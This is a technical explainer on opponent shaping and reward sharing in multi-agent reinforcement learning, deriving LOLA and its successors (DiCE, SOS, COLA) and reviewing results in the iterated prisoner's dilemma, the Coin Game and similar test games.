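# Opponent shaping and reward sharing: inducing cooperation among self-interested learning agents, and what the methods assume

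## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate

Opponent shaping and reward sharing are two families of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. When agents each learn to maximise their own reward, they often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they need be. Both families of methods address this problem. In opponent shaping, an agent acts to influence how the others learn. In reward sharing, an agent's reward depends partly on the reward another agent receives. "Opponent" in this literature means any other agent in the game, including one it would be beneficial to cooperate with.

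A policy is an agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. The policy may be a single number in a small game, but in a large one it is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect, given every agent's policy. Later rewards normally count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Policy gradient methods estimate how the value would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. An agent that does this for its own reward, and treats the other agents as fixed, is a naive learner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses this term for its baseline.

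In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. General-sum games drop that restriction, so the players' interests may partly coincide and partly conflict. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any player.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each; a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let p be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and q the probability that agent 2 does. Agent 1's expected reward is

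V₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

The slope of V₁ with respect to p is −(1 + q), which lies between −1 and −2. Agent 1's gradient therefore points towards defection whatever agent 2 does, and it is steepest when agent 2 always cooperates. The slope with respect to q is 4 − p, which is at least 3, so agent 1 gains more from agent 2's cooperation than it loses from its own. But agent 1 does not control q, and a naive learner's update does not include the slope with respect to q.

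Suppose both agents start with a one-half probability of cooperating, which gives each an expected reward of 2.25, and both take a gradient step of size 0.1. Each lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.35. If only one agent had taken the step, its expected reward would have risen to about 2.48. Because both did, each agent's expected reward falls to about 1.93. Further steps take them to mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each receives a reward of 1. A single learner that set both probabilities to a shared value p would reach full cooperation, because the expected reward per agent would be V = 1 + 3p − p², whose slope, 3 − 2p, is positive for all p between 0 and 1.

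### The repeated game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two agents play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds, which changes the equilibria. A memory-one strategy reacts only to the last joint action, so five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues justify considering only memory-one strategies by citing Press and Dyson's result that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the game to be played as memory-one.

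Tit-for-tat is the best-known member of the class. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When γ is 0.96, a player who always cooperates against it earns a discounted average of 3 per round, one who always defects earns about 1.16, and one who alternates between the two earns about 2.55. Cooperation is the best reply whenever γ is at least two thirds, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, implies that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, good and bad.

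Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, give the two usual reasons why independent learners rarely reach good equilibria. First, there are many equilibria, and agents that each optimise their own reward can easily converge on a poor one. Second, each agent's environment is non-stationary because it includes the other agents, which change as they learn, while standard single-agent algorithms assume a stationary environment.

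The payoffs above explain why the agents drift towards defection. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability a after agent 1 has cooperated, and with probability b after agent 1 has defected. Over a long game with little discounting, the slope agent 1 faces is (4 − p)(a − b) − (1 + q). Cooperating more raises agent 1's return only if the gap a − b, which measures how strongly agent 2 reciprocates, exceeds (1 + q)/(4 − p). When both agents cooperate half the time, that threshold is about 0.43. Newly initialised policies are random, so their gaps are scattered around zero and most pairs start below the threshold. Meanwhile, agent 2 is learning to defect for the same reason, which pushes both a and b down and closes any gap between them.

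Foerster and colleagues measured this result in naive learners with exact gradients, using payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Over 50 training runs, the learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, which is nearly full mutual defection. The standard deviation was 0.14, as it would be if one run ended in cooperation and 49 in defection. The same results list tit-for-tat at about 20 per cent for naive learners, but given the rewards, that figure cannot mean that a fifth of the runs ended in cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran the experiment and also got −1.98. More capable policies do not solve the problem by themselves. Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, which can react to the whole history of an episode,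 only against one another, and these also collapsed into mutual defection.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove an exception in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They study Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. They show that such learners can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The starting estimates must be optimistic enough, and the players must be copies that read and update one table. Sharing a table matters a good deal because, in the simplest version of the proof, without random exploration, the two copies always act alike. Neither ever defects alone, so the learner only compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, much like the single learner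 above that set both probabilities.

Whether Pavlov is an equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. A player who defects once against Pavlov and then plays Pavlov again earns 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, while continuing to cooperate earns 3 and 3. The sums are equal, so any discounting makes defecting better, and Pavlov narrowly fails to be an equilibrium under the payoffs used here. The theorem covers games with a weaker temptation to defect. Bertrand and colleagues also observed the move to cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table. So although separate gradient learners have a strong tendency to defect, not all simple learners do.

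### The games used as tests

Much of the evidence on shaping comes from two-player games whose payoffs fit on one line. The payoffs below for Chicken and Stag Hunt come from Lee and colleagues.

| Game | Rewards |
|---|---|
| IPD | 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 for a lone defector and its victim |
| Matching pennies | One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ |
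| Chicken | 3 each if both swerve, 4 for going straight against a swerver (who gets 1), 0 each for a crash |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each for hunting stag together; a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the hare hunter gets 3 |

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating. Its only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. The game is used to test whether learning is stable. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners never settled and drifted into nearly deterministic play that the other side could exploit.

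The remaining three are social dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) requires that mutual cooperation be better than both mutual defection and being exploited, and that players have at least one of two motives for defecting. The motives are greed, where defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when most others cooperate, and fear, where it does so when few others cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has both, since a defector gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. Chicken has only greed, because swerving is better against a driver who goes straight. Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by leaving a joint stag hunt.

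The Coin Game, introduced in Lerer and Peysakhovich's *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), extends the dilemma over time and space. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents that take every coin they can average zero points, and Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners do pick up coins regardless of colour. Scores from different papers are seldom comparable because versions of the game differ. For example, Foerster and colleagues have one coin on the grid at a time, while Lee and colleagues have two. Lerer and Peysakhovich built agents that, like tit-for-tat, start by cooperating, respond to defection and then try to return to cooperation. Foerster and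 colleagues object that this reciprocity is coded by hand rather than learned.

Cleanup and Harvest are larger games. In the versions used by Hughes and colleagues, five agents with a limited field of view collect apples worth 1 point each and can fine one another with a beam. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows apple growth until no apples appear. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the aquifer, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped. In Harvest, apples regrow faster where more of them remain, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Ordinary actor-critic learners, which use a form of policy gradient, failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

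Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this failure in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of such games. They trained agents with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, first on individual reward and then on a common reward that pools what everyone earns. Returns rose from 0 to 970 in Cleanup, from 67 to 420 in the open version of Harvest, and from 39 to 164 in their version of the Coin Game. The agents could evidently learn to cooperate, but individual rewards gave them no incentive to. The motive for defecting differed between games. In Cleanup it was greed, since a free-rider does well once enough others clean, and at least three cleaners were needed before apples grew. In open Harvest it was fear, and a single defector who took the last apple of each patch was enough to ruin the others' returns. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) still uses both games, adding generated maps and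 hidden rules that agents must work out as they play.

### Two remedies and the access they need

Both remedies add something that the naive learner's gradient leaves out. In the one-shot game, the slope of agent 1's reward with respect to p was −(1 + q). If agent 2 adjusts q in response to p, then agent 1's choice of p also affects its own reward through q, by 4 − p for each unit that q changes. An opponent shaper can account for this effect by differentiating through the opponent's next learning step, as in the LOLA method of Foerster and colleagues, or by learning over many of the opponent's updates how its own behaviour changes the opponent's. The shaper remains selfish and may use the same influence for extortion, making cooperation the opponent's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains.

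Another approach is to change the rewards. If agent 1 also receives a fraction w of agent 2's reward, the slope of its reward gains a term w(4 − q), and if w is large enough, cooperating is in agent 1's own interest. The fraction may be fixed in advance, or agents may transfer reward to one another as they go, trade shares of future reward, or sign contracts.

An agent's reward can also depend on the others' rewards without any payment between them. Hughes and colleagues penalized agents for earning more or less than the others. The penalty for earning more helped most in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it. In Harvest, the penalty for earning less helped most, and one agent in five with this penalty made a difference because it learned to fine those that over-harvested. To compute these penalties, every agent had to see a running average of everyone's rewards, so the method assumes a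 setting where this information is available.

The demands vary a great deal from method to method. In the IPD they would look like this:

| Access | What it means in the IPD |
|---|---|
| Actions | Seeing whether the opponent cooperated in the last round |
| Rewards | Knowing what the opponent earned, or its whole payoff table |
| Policy | Knowing the opponent's five probabilities |
| Parameters | Reading the numbers, such as network weights, that produce those probabilities |
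| Learning rule | Knowing how the opponent updates, for instance by one gradient step of known size after each match |
| Payment channel | Being able to hand over part of one's own reward, in a form that counts as reward for the recipient |
| Enforceable promises | Being able to commit to a later payment or action that one cannot then withdraw |

White-box access combines two of these, since the shaper reads the opponent's parameters and differentiates through its learning rule. A method may also need more information during training than in use. The update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered learned from exact values of its policies during training, but in later matches it used only its own payoffs, its own policy and the record of play. Even the naive learner in that study's matrix games received the opponent's full policy after every match so that it could compute exact gradients.

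## Differentiating through an opponent's learning step: LOLA

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) accounts for changes in the opponent's policy, which a naive learner assumes is fixed. The shaper predicts that the opponent will take one naive learning step, calculates how its own policy would change that step, and adjusts its policy to make the step more favourable to itself.

### Deriving the update

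Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their values. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In the method of Foerster and colleagues, the shaper instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

its value after the opponent has moved by Δθ₂. They take the opponent to be a naive learner, so the predicted move is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to the shaper's and the opponent's parameters. The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate that the shaper assumes the opponent has. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method, points out that it may differ from the opponent's real learning rate.

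If the move is small, a first-order expansion gives a good approximation:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The added product is the opponent's move times what that move is worth to the shaper. Both of its factors depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives a gradient with three parts:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂.

The naive gradient is ∇₁V₁. The shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁, contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives with a row for each of the shaper's parameters and a column for each of the opponent's. Each entry measures how changing one of the shaper's parameters affects the opponent's incentive to change one of its own. Multiplying by ∇₂V₁ weights these effects by how much each opponent parameter affects V₁. The anticipation term, (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂, holds the opponent's step fixed and includes only its effect on the shaper's own gradient.

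Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term, because they wanted the method to concentrate on the direction of the opponent's learning, and left its effect to later work. With δ as the shaper's own step size, their rule changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restored the anticipation term. They also tested the method without the shaping term but with the anticipation term. This gives an older method called LookAhead, in which an agent predicts the opponent's step and responds to it but doesn't try to change it.

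*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes the gradient as a direct term plus a shaping term for any internal state that the opponent updates by a known, differentiable rule. LOLA is the case where that state is the opponent's policy parameters.

### How large the look-ahead rate must be

A game with one parameter per agent shows when shaping outweighs the naive gradient. Agent 2 does agent 1 a favour with probability y, and agent 1 returns it with probability x. Giving a favour costs c and receiving one is worth b, so

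V₁ = y(b − cx) and V₂ = y(bx − c).

Take b = 3, c = 1 and x = y = 0.5.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's naive gradient on x | −cy | −0.5 |
| Worth to agent 1 of a rise in y | b − cx | 2.5 |
| Agent 2's naive gradient on y | bx − c | 0.5 |
| Effect of x on agent 2's gradient | b | 3 |

A naive agent 1 returns fewer favours because returning them only lowers its payoff. Once x falls below one third, agent 2 loses by giving, so it also gives less, until the favours stop.

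For a shaper with look-ahead rate η, the shaping term is η × 3 × 2.5 = 7.5η. Reciprocity grows only if this term exceeds 0.5, which requires η above about 0.067. Including the anticipation term would add −0.5η and raise the threshold to about 0.071. LookAhead's gradient is −0.5 − 0.5η, which is negative at every look-ahead rate, so an agent using it also stops returning favours.

Suppose the rate is 0.1 and agent 1 considers raising x from 0.5 to 0.6. If y stayed fixed, this would lower agent 1's value from 1.25 to 1.20. But agent 2 is about to raise y, to 0.55 if x is 0.5 and to 0.58 if x is 0.6. After that step, agent 1's value is about 1.375 in the first case and 1.392 in the second, so the gain from agent 2's larger step outweighs the immediate loss from raising x.

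The threshold changes as the agents learn. In general it is cy / (b(b − cx)), which reaches one sixth when both agents always cooperate. With a look-ahead rate above one sixth, agent 1's gradient on x is positive everywhere, and the pair ends in full cooperation with a value of 2 each. With a rate of 0.1, and much smaller actual steps by both agents, the pair settles at x = 1/3 and y = 0.8, where agent 2 only breaks even and agent 1 gets about 2.13. The division of the gains therefore depends on the look-ahead rate, which the shaper only assumes. A higher assumed rate makes the shaper more generous because it expects a larger response to each favour it returns.

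In the IPD, x corresponds to the difference between an agent's probability of cooperating after its opponent cooperates and after its opponent defects. Because the opponent's cooperation is worth a lot to the shaper, LOLA should increase this difference from the start, even when both policies are random. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. From nearly random policies and with a large enough look-ahead rate, LOLA always moved towards tit-for-tat, which cooperates if and only if the opponent has just cooperated. Naive learners reached tit-for-tat only when they started close to it.

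### Results with exact gradients

With memory-one strategies, the shaper can calculate all these derivatives exactly. The agents' probabilities determine how likely each joint action is in the first round (a vector p₀) and how likely each joint action is to follow each other one (a matrix P). The value is

V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁,

where r₁ lists agent 1's payoffs for the four joint actions and I is the identity matrix. Software can differentiate this formula as often as needed.

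Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive learners 50 times each. In their IPD, each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The table also includes a version that estimates the derivatives from sampled play. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Learners | IPD reward per round | Equilibrium play in matching pennies | Reward per round in matching pennies |
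|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | −1.98 (0.14) | 0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive, sampled | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

Most LOLA pairs in the IPD ended near tit-for-tat. The paper reports a share of 81 per cent with exact gradients and 66 per cent with sampled ones, but the same measure gives an implausible figure for naive learners, so the rewards are more reliable evidence.

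Other groups have reproduced the exact result. In results averaged across 300 runs, Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA mostly reached tit-for-tat, while naive learners and LookAhead mostly defected. This comparison isolates the effect of the shaping term well, since LookAhead also predicts the opponent's step and lacks only that term. LookAhead does have the advantage of staying at an equilibrium it has reached, which LOLA may fail to do. When Zhao and colleagues tuned LOLA's learning rates, it reached tit-for-tat every time with a policy that was a table of five probabilities, but often did not with a neural network.

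LOLA stabilises learning in matching pennies. In the one-shot game, let u and v measure how far each agent leans towards heads, from −1 to 1, so that V₁ = uv and V₂ = −uv. Naive gradients are v for agent 1 and −u for agent 2, which send the pair around the equilibrium at zero in a widening spiral. LOLA adds −ηu to agent 1's gradient and −ηv to agent 2's, where η is the learning rate each assumes for its opponent, and these terms pull both agents back towards even play. With the step size and η both at 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 1 per cent per step, whereas naive learning would increase it by 1 per cent. Foerster and colleagues give the same explanation, that exploiting an opponent's lean raises the immediate payoff but exposes the exploiter to the opponent's next step.

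### Whether it pays to adopt the rule

An agent could also choose which learning rule to use. Foerster and colleagues paired different learners in the IPD, again with exact gradients. They included a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA learner and therefore needs third derivatives. Each cell gives the row learner's reward per round, then the column learner's.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
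|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Against a naive learner, the switch to LOLA also raises the opponent's reward, from −1.99 to −1.54. An agent that switches from LOLA to second-order LOLA against a LOLA opponent lowers its own reward from −1.04 to −1.17. This suggests that agents have no incentive to keep moving to higher orders, at least in this game and among these three rules. Foerster and colleagues don't claim to prove this, and they expect that an adversary that searches more widely than gradient methods do might find ways to exploit LOLA.

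The LOLA paper also reports a round-robin tournament in which each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. The other algorithms were two kinds of Q-learner, a policy hill-climber, and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its learning rate according to whether it is winning. LOLA had the highest average reward in the IPD and ranked in the middle in matching pennies. The Q-learners don't take the gradient step that LOLA predicts, so the IPD result is some evidence that LOLA can do well with only a rough prediction of its opponent's learning. But the tournament included few algorithms, and LOLA's competitors dated from 2002 or earlier. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports a much more recent tournament, in which its newly discovered update rule ranked first.

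### Estimating the update from play

In most games the agents have no formula for the value and must estimate its derivatives by playing. They usually do this using each action's score, which is the slope of the logarithm of its probability and shows how to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. Multiplying the reward by the score and averaging over many plays gives the gradient. For the mixed second derivative, the reward is multiplied by both agents' scores. This works because the agents pick their actions independently, so the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their separate probabilities.

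The favour game shows how noisy such estimates are. At x = y = 0.5, every score is 2 or −2. If agent 2 does a favour and agent 1 returns it, agent 2's reward is 2 and the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If agent 1 doesn't return it, the reward is −1 and the estimate is −1 × −2 × 2 = 4. If agent 2 does no favour, the estimate is 0. These outcomes have probabilities of one quarter, one quarter and one half, so the average estimate is 3, which is correct. But the standard deviation of an estimate from a single play is about 3.3, which is larger than the value being estimated.

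Longer games make the gradient estimate noisier. The estimator of Foerster and colleagues multiplies agent 2's reward in each round by two sums, one for each agent, of the scores of all actions up to that round. The spread of each sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the spread of their product grows roughly in proportion to that number. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes per update and subtracted a learned value estimate from returns to reduce the noise. They tested second-order LOLA only with exact values because sampled third derivatives are even noisier.

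The usual policy-gradient loss also causes a problem when LOLA is implemented with automatic differentiation, because it treats the sampled rewards as fixed numbers. Agent 2's loss then contains agent 2's parameters but not agent 1's, so differentiating agent 2's update with respect to θ₁ returns zero and the shaping term vanishes.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solved this with an operator they call MagicBox. Let τ be the sum of the log-probabilities of a set of actions, and let stop(τ) be the same number with its derivative set to zero. The operator is

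exp(τ − stop(τ)).

The operator's value is always 1 because its two terms cancel, but its derivative is the operator times the sum of the actions' scores. Programmers multiply each reward by the operator applied to all actions up to that round. This leaves the total unchanged, and each differentiation brings in the missing scores. Differentiating once for each agent in the favour game gives exactly the estimates of 8, 4 and 0 above. The estimates are provably right on average for derivatives of any order. In the IPD with 100,000 samples, they had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact gradient and 0.97 with the exact second derivatives.

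DiCE also removes the need for the first-order expansion. In LOLA-DiCE, the shaper simulates the opponent's learning and differentiates through the simulation:

1. Copy the opponent's parameters.
2. Play a batch of simulated episodes against the copy and move the copy one gradient step up the opponent's return. Repeat for each further look-ahead step.
3. Play a new batch against the updated copy.
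4. Differentiate the shaper's return through all the copy's updates and move the shaper's own parameters.

LOLA-DiCE keeps the anticipation term that the original rule dropped, and it can look more than one step ahead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues tested it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with 150 rounds per episode, batches of 64 and five runs for each method. LOLA-DiCE reached high joint rewards, while the original sampled LOLA did not learn stably with batches that small. The look-ahead rate was 1 and the agents' actual learning rate was 0.3, so each agent assumed that the other learned more than three times as fast as the other really did.

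That mismatch may be useful. An opponent that learns slowly responds little to any single update, but its responses accumulate over many. LOLA counts only the immediate effect, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists among LOLA's main limitations. Setting the look-ahead rate above the opponent's true learning rate partly makes up for the later responses that LOLA leaves out. Researchers therefore tend to tune the rate to get good results. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tried eight values for LOLA-DiCE in one version of the IPD.

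DiCE makes the estimates correct on average but leaves much of their variance. In *Loaded DiCE*, Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) attribute this to DiCE's use of raw sampled returns and its lack of a baseline for higher derivatives. They replace the returns with advantages, which measure how much better an action was than the policy's average in that situation. They also add a factor λ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of earlier actions in the higher derivatives. At λ = 1 the estimates are correct on average if the advantages are, while lower values add some bias but reduce noise. They tested the estimator on small random decision problems and simulated robot control, but Zhao and colleagues adopted it for their LOLA experiments.

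### The Coin Game and models of the opponent

The Coin Game was the first test of LOLA with neural network policies. Foerster and colleagues used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and trained each type of agent ten times. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. A coin adds 1 to the joint score if it matches the colour of the agent that picks it up and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, so LOLA agents averaged about 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1.

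These figures need caution because Zhao and colleagues describe the original results as irreproducible. They attribute this to errors in the original code, including one that always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it together.

So far the shaper has had white-box access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version without it, in which the shaper watches the opponent play and fits a model to what it sees. The fitted parameters are those that make the observed actions most likely:

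θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π(action of agent 2 at time t | situation at time t),

where π is the modelled policy. The shaper keeps refitting to recent play, because the opponent keeps changing, and uses θ̂₂ wherever the LOLA update calls for θ₂. In the Coin Game, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent. By the same arithmetic, that is 0.2 points per coin, a third of what the agents achieved with access to parameters. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the fitted parameters, which add both noise and bias to the gradient.

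The model only removes the need to read the opponent's parameters. The shaper must still observe the opponent's actions and the situations in which it took them. It must also know the opponent's rewards, because the shaping term uses derivatives of V₂ and the shaper can't infer those rewards from actions alone. It still assumes that the opponent learns by a naive gradient step at the look-ahead rate. With LOLA-DiCE, it also needs a simulator of the game.

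The opponent's policy also has to stay fixed long enough to be modelled. Foerster and colleagues had the agents play each batch of episodes in parallel and updated policies only between batches. When Zhao and colleagues fitted opponent models for their own variant of LOLA in the IPD, they used 200 batches of 2,000 episodes, or 400,000 episodes, between each set of policy updates.

A model that predicts every action correctly may still predict the wrong learning step. Suppose agent 2 in the favour game adjusts y directly, but the shaper models y as a logistic function of some parameter, as neural networks commonly do. At y = 0.5, a gradient step on that parameter moves y only one sixteenth as far as a direct step at the same rate. The look-ahead rate needed for reciprocity to grow therefore rises from 0.067 to about 1.07, although both descriptions give the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues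 found a similar failure in the IPD. They gave the shaper perfect knowledge of the opponent's policy and varied only how the model represented it. LOLA learned to reciprocate when the model was a plain table or a neural network. When they rewrote the table in different coordinates, LOLA's average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation fell from 1.00 to 0.23.

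## Repairing LOLA's fixed points, consistency and dependence on parameters

LOLA's update rule has faults even with exact derivatives and full access to the opponent's parameters. Two LOLA agents can move away from a point where neither has a reason to move. Each also mispredicts how the other learns, because it assumes the other is a naive learner rather than another LOLA agent. The result also depends on how the policies are parameterized. Researchers have proposed a separate repair for each fault.

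### Leaving points where no agent wants to move

Letcher and colleagues built the tandem game to show how LOLA can make both agents worse off. Two agents sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but the bicycle moves well only if one of them pedals backwards. Each agent minimises a loss, which is the negative of a value:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

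The slope of each agent's loss with respect to its own force is 2(x + y − 1), which is zero when x + y = 1, so naive learners stay at any such point. At the symmetric point, x = y = 0.5, both losses are 0.

Suppose both agents use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and keep the anticipation term. At x + y = 1, agent 1's naive gradient and anticipation term are both zero. But agent 1 calculates that each extra unit of x would make a naive agent 2 reduce y by 0.2, and that each unit of that reduction would lower L₁ by 2. Pedalling harder therefore seems to gain 0.4 per unit, so agent 1 raises x. Agent 2 makes the same calculation and raises y. With look-ahead rate α, they stop at

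x + y = (1 − 2α) / (1 − 4α),

which is 4/3 when α is 0.1. At x = y = 2/3, each loss is 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44. Dropping the anticipation term, as Foerster and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem: the pair then settles at x + y = 5/4, with losses of about 0.31. With the full rule and a rate of one quarter or more, the pair never settles.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", but agent 1's calculation is right if agent 2 is naive. In that case, with actual steps of size 0.1, x + y approaches 1.125. Agent 1 then raises x by 0.025 per step while agent 2 lowers y by the same amount, so agent 1's loss falls without limit. The harm comes from both agents trying this at once.

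LookAhead, which leaves out the shaping term, stays at x + y = 1 but mostly defects in the IPD. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the repair that Letcher and colleagues propose, therefore keeps an adjustable share of the shaping term:

SOS gradient = LookAhead gradient + p × shaping term.

With p = 0 this is LookAhead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA. Before each step, SOS sets p to the smaller of two limits:

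1. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead gradient, the limit keeps it from cancelling more than a fixed fraction a of that gradient. Otherwise the limit is 1.
2. If the length of the naive gradient is below a threshold b, the limit is that length squared, so shaping fades out near a fixed point. Otherwise the limit is 1.

At LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, the shaping term cancels the LookAhead gradient. With a = 0.5, SOS keeps only half of the shaping term, so the pair moves back towards x + y = 1. Over 300 runs, losses averaged 0 with SOS and 4/9 with LOLA.

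Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. At a stable fixed point, every agent's own gradient is zero, and the naive gradients do not push the agents further away after a small displacement. Letcher and colleagues also prove that, at small learning rates, SOS can converge only to fixed points of the game. From a random start, it almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction leading away.

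The convergence proof requires smooth losses and an invertible matrix of second derivatives at the fixed point. The tandem game fails the second condition because its fixed points form a line, so the evidence for SOS there is mainly experimental. The learning rate also matters. When the *COLA* paper tested the tandem game with a rate of 1, SOS diverged along with LOLA.

Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since a stable fixed point may be a poor outcome. In the IPD, Letcher and colleagues kept b at 0.1 so that shaping would not fade out near such points, and SOS learned almost the same tit-for-tat policies as LOLA. SOS also needs at least as much access as LOLA. It calculates a single value of p from all the agents' gradients, and every agent uses that value. The guarantees therefore apply when all the agents run SOS, and don't cover a single SOS agent facing some other learner.

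### Predicting an opponent that is also shaping

At the tandem game's fixed points, where x + y = 1, each LOLA agent wrongly expects the other to stay still. Letcher had suggested that this inconsistency drove LOLA away from fixed points. If so, agents that predicted each other correctly should stay there.

Going beyond second-order LOLA can improve the predictions. Each order assumes an opponent of the order below. If the updates converge as the order rises, two agents using the limiting update predict each other correctly. But each order needs higher derivatives, and the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with a rate of 1, starting from x + y = 1, the naive update is 0 and the next three orders give updates of 4, 12 and 28. Working through the algebra shows that the sequence converges only at rates below 0.375. This fits the measurements in *COLA*, where the prediction error fell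 between first and sixth order at a rate of 0.3 but barely changed at 0.5.

Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed that their method, competitive gradient descent, would recover the higher orders of LOLA and so give a more direct way to reach their limit. The *COLA* paper proves that it instead recovers higher orders of LookAhead, which do not include opponent shaping. Competitive gradient descent learned to defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

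COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for correct predictions directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the changes that the agents make to their parameters, each a function of both agents' current parameters. They are consistent if, everywhere,

f₁ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] and f₂ = −α ∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)].

In each equation, an agent's change is the LOLA step it would take given the other agent's update function. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ by two neural networks. It samples many pairs of parameters, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation, and trains the networks to reduce it. The trained networks supply the updates when the agents learn the game. COLA needs only second derivatives and can work where raising LOLA's order fails. At a rate of 1 in the tandem game, the squared error was 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, but practically zero for COLA.

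The result contradicted the suggestion about fixed points. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the equations have a solution in which the tandem pair settles at x + y ≈ 1.17, with a loss of 0.20 each at the symmetric point. That is less than half of LOLA's loss, but the pair still moves away from x + y = 1. Each agent now predicts the other's step correctly and still calculates that it can gain by making the other ease off. The *COLA* paper proves that, at any look-ahead rate, no linear solution for this game preserves more than one of its fixed points.

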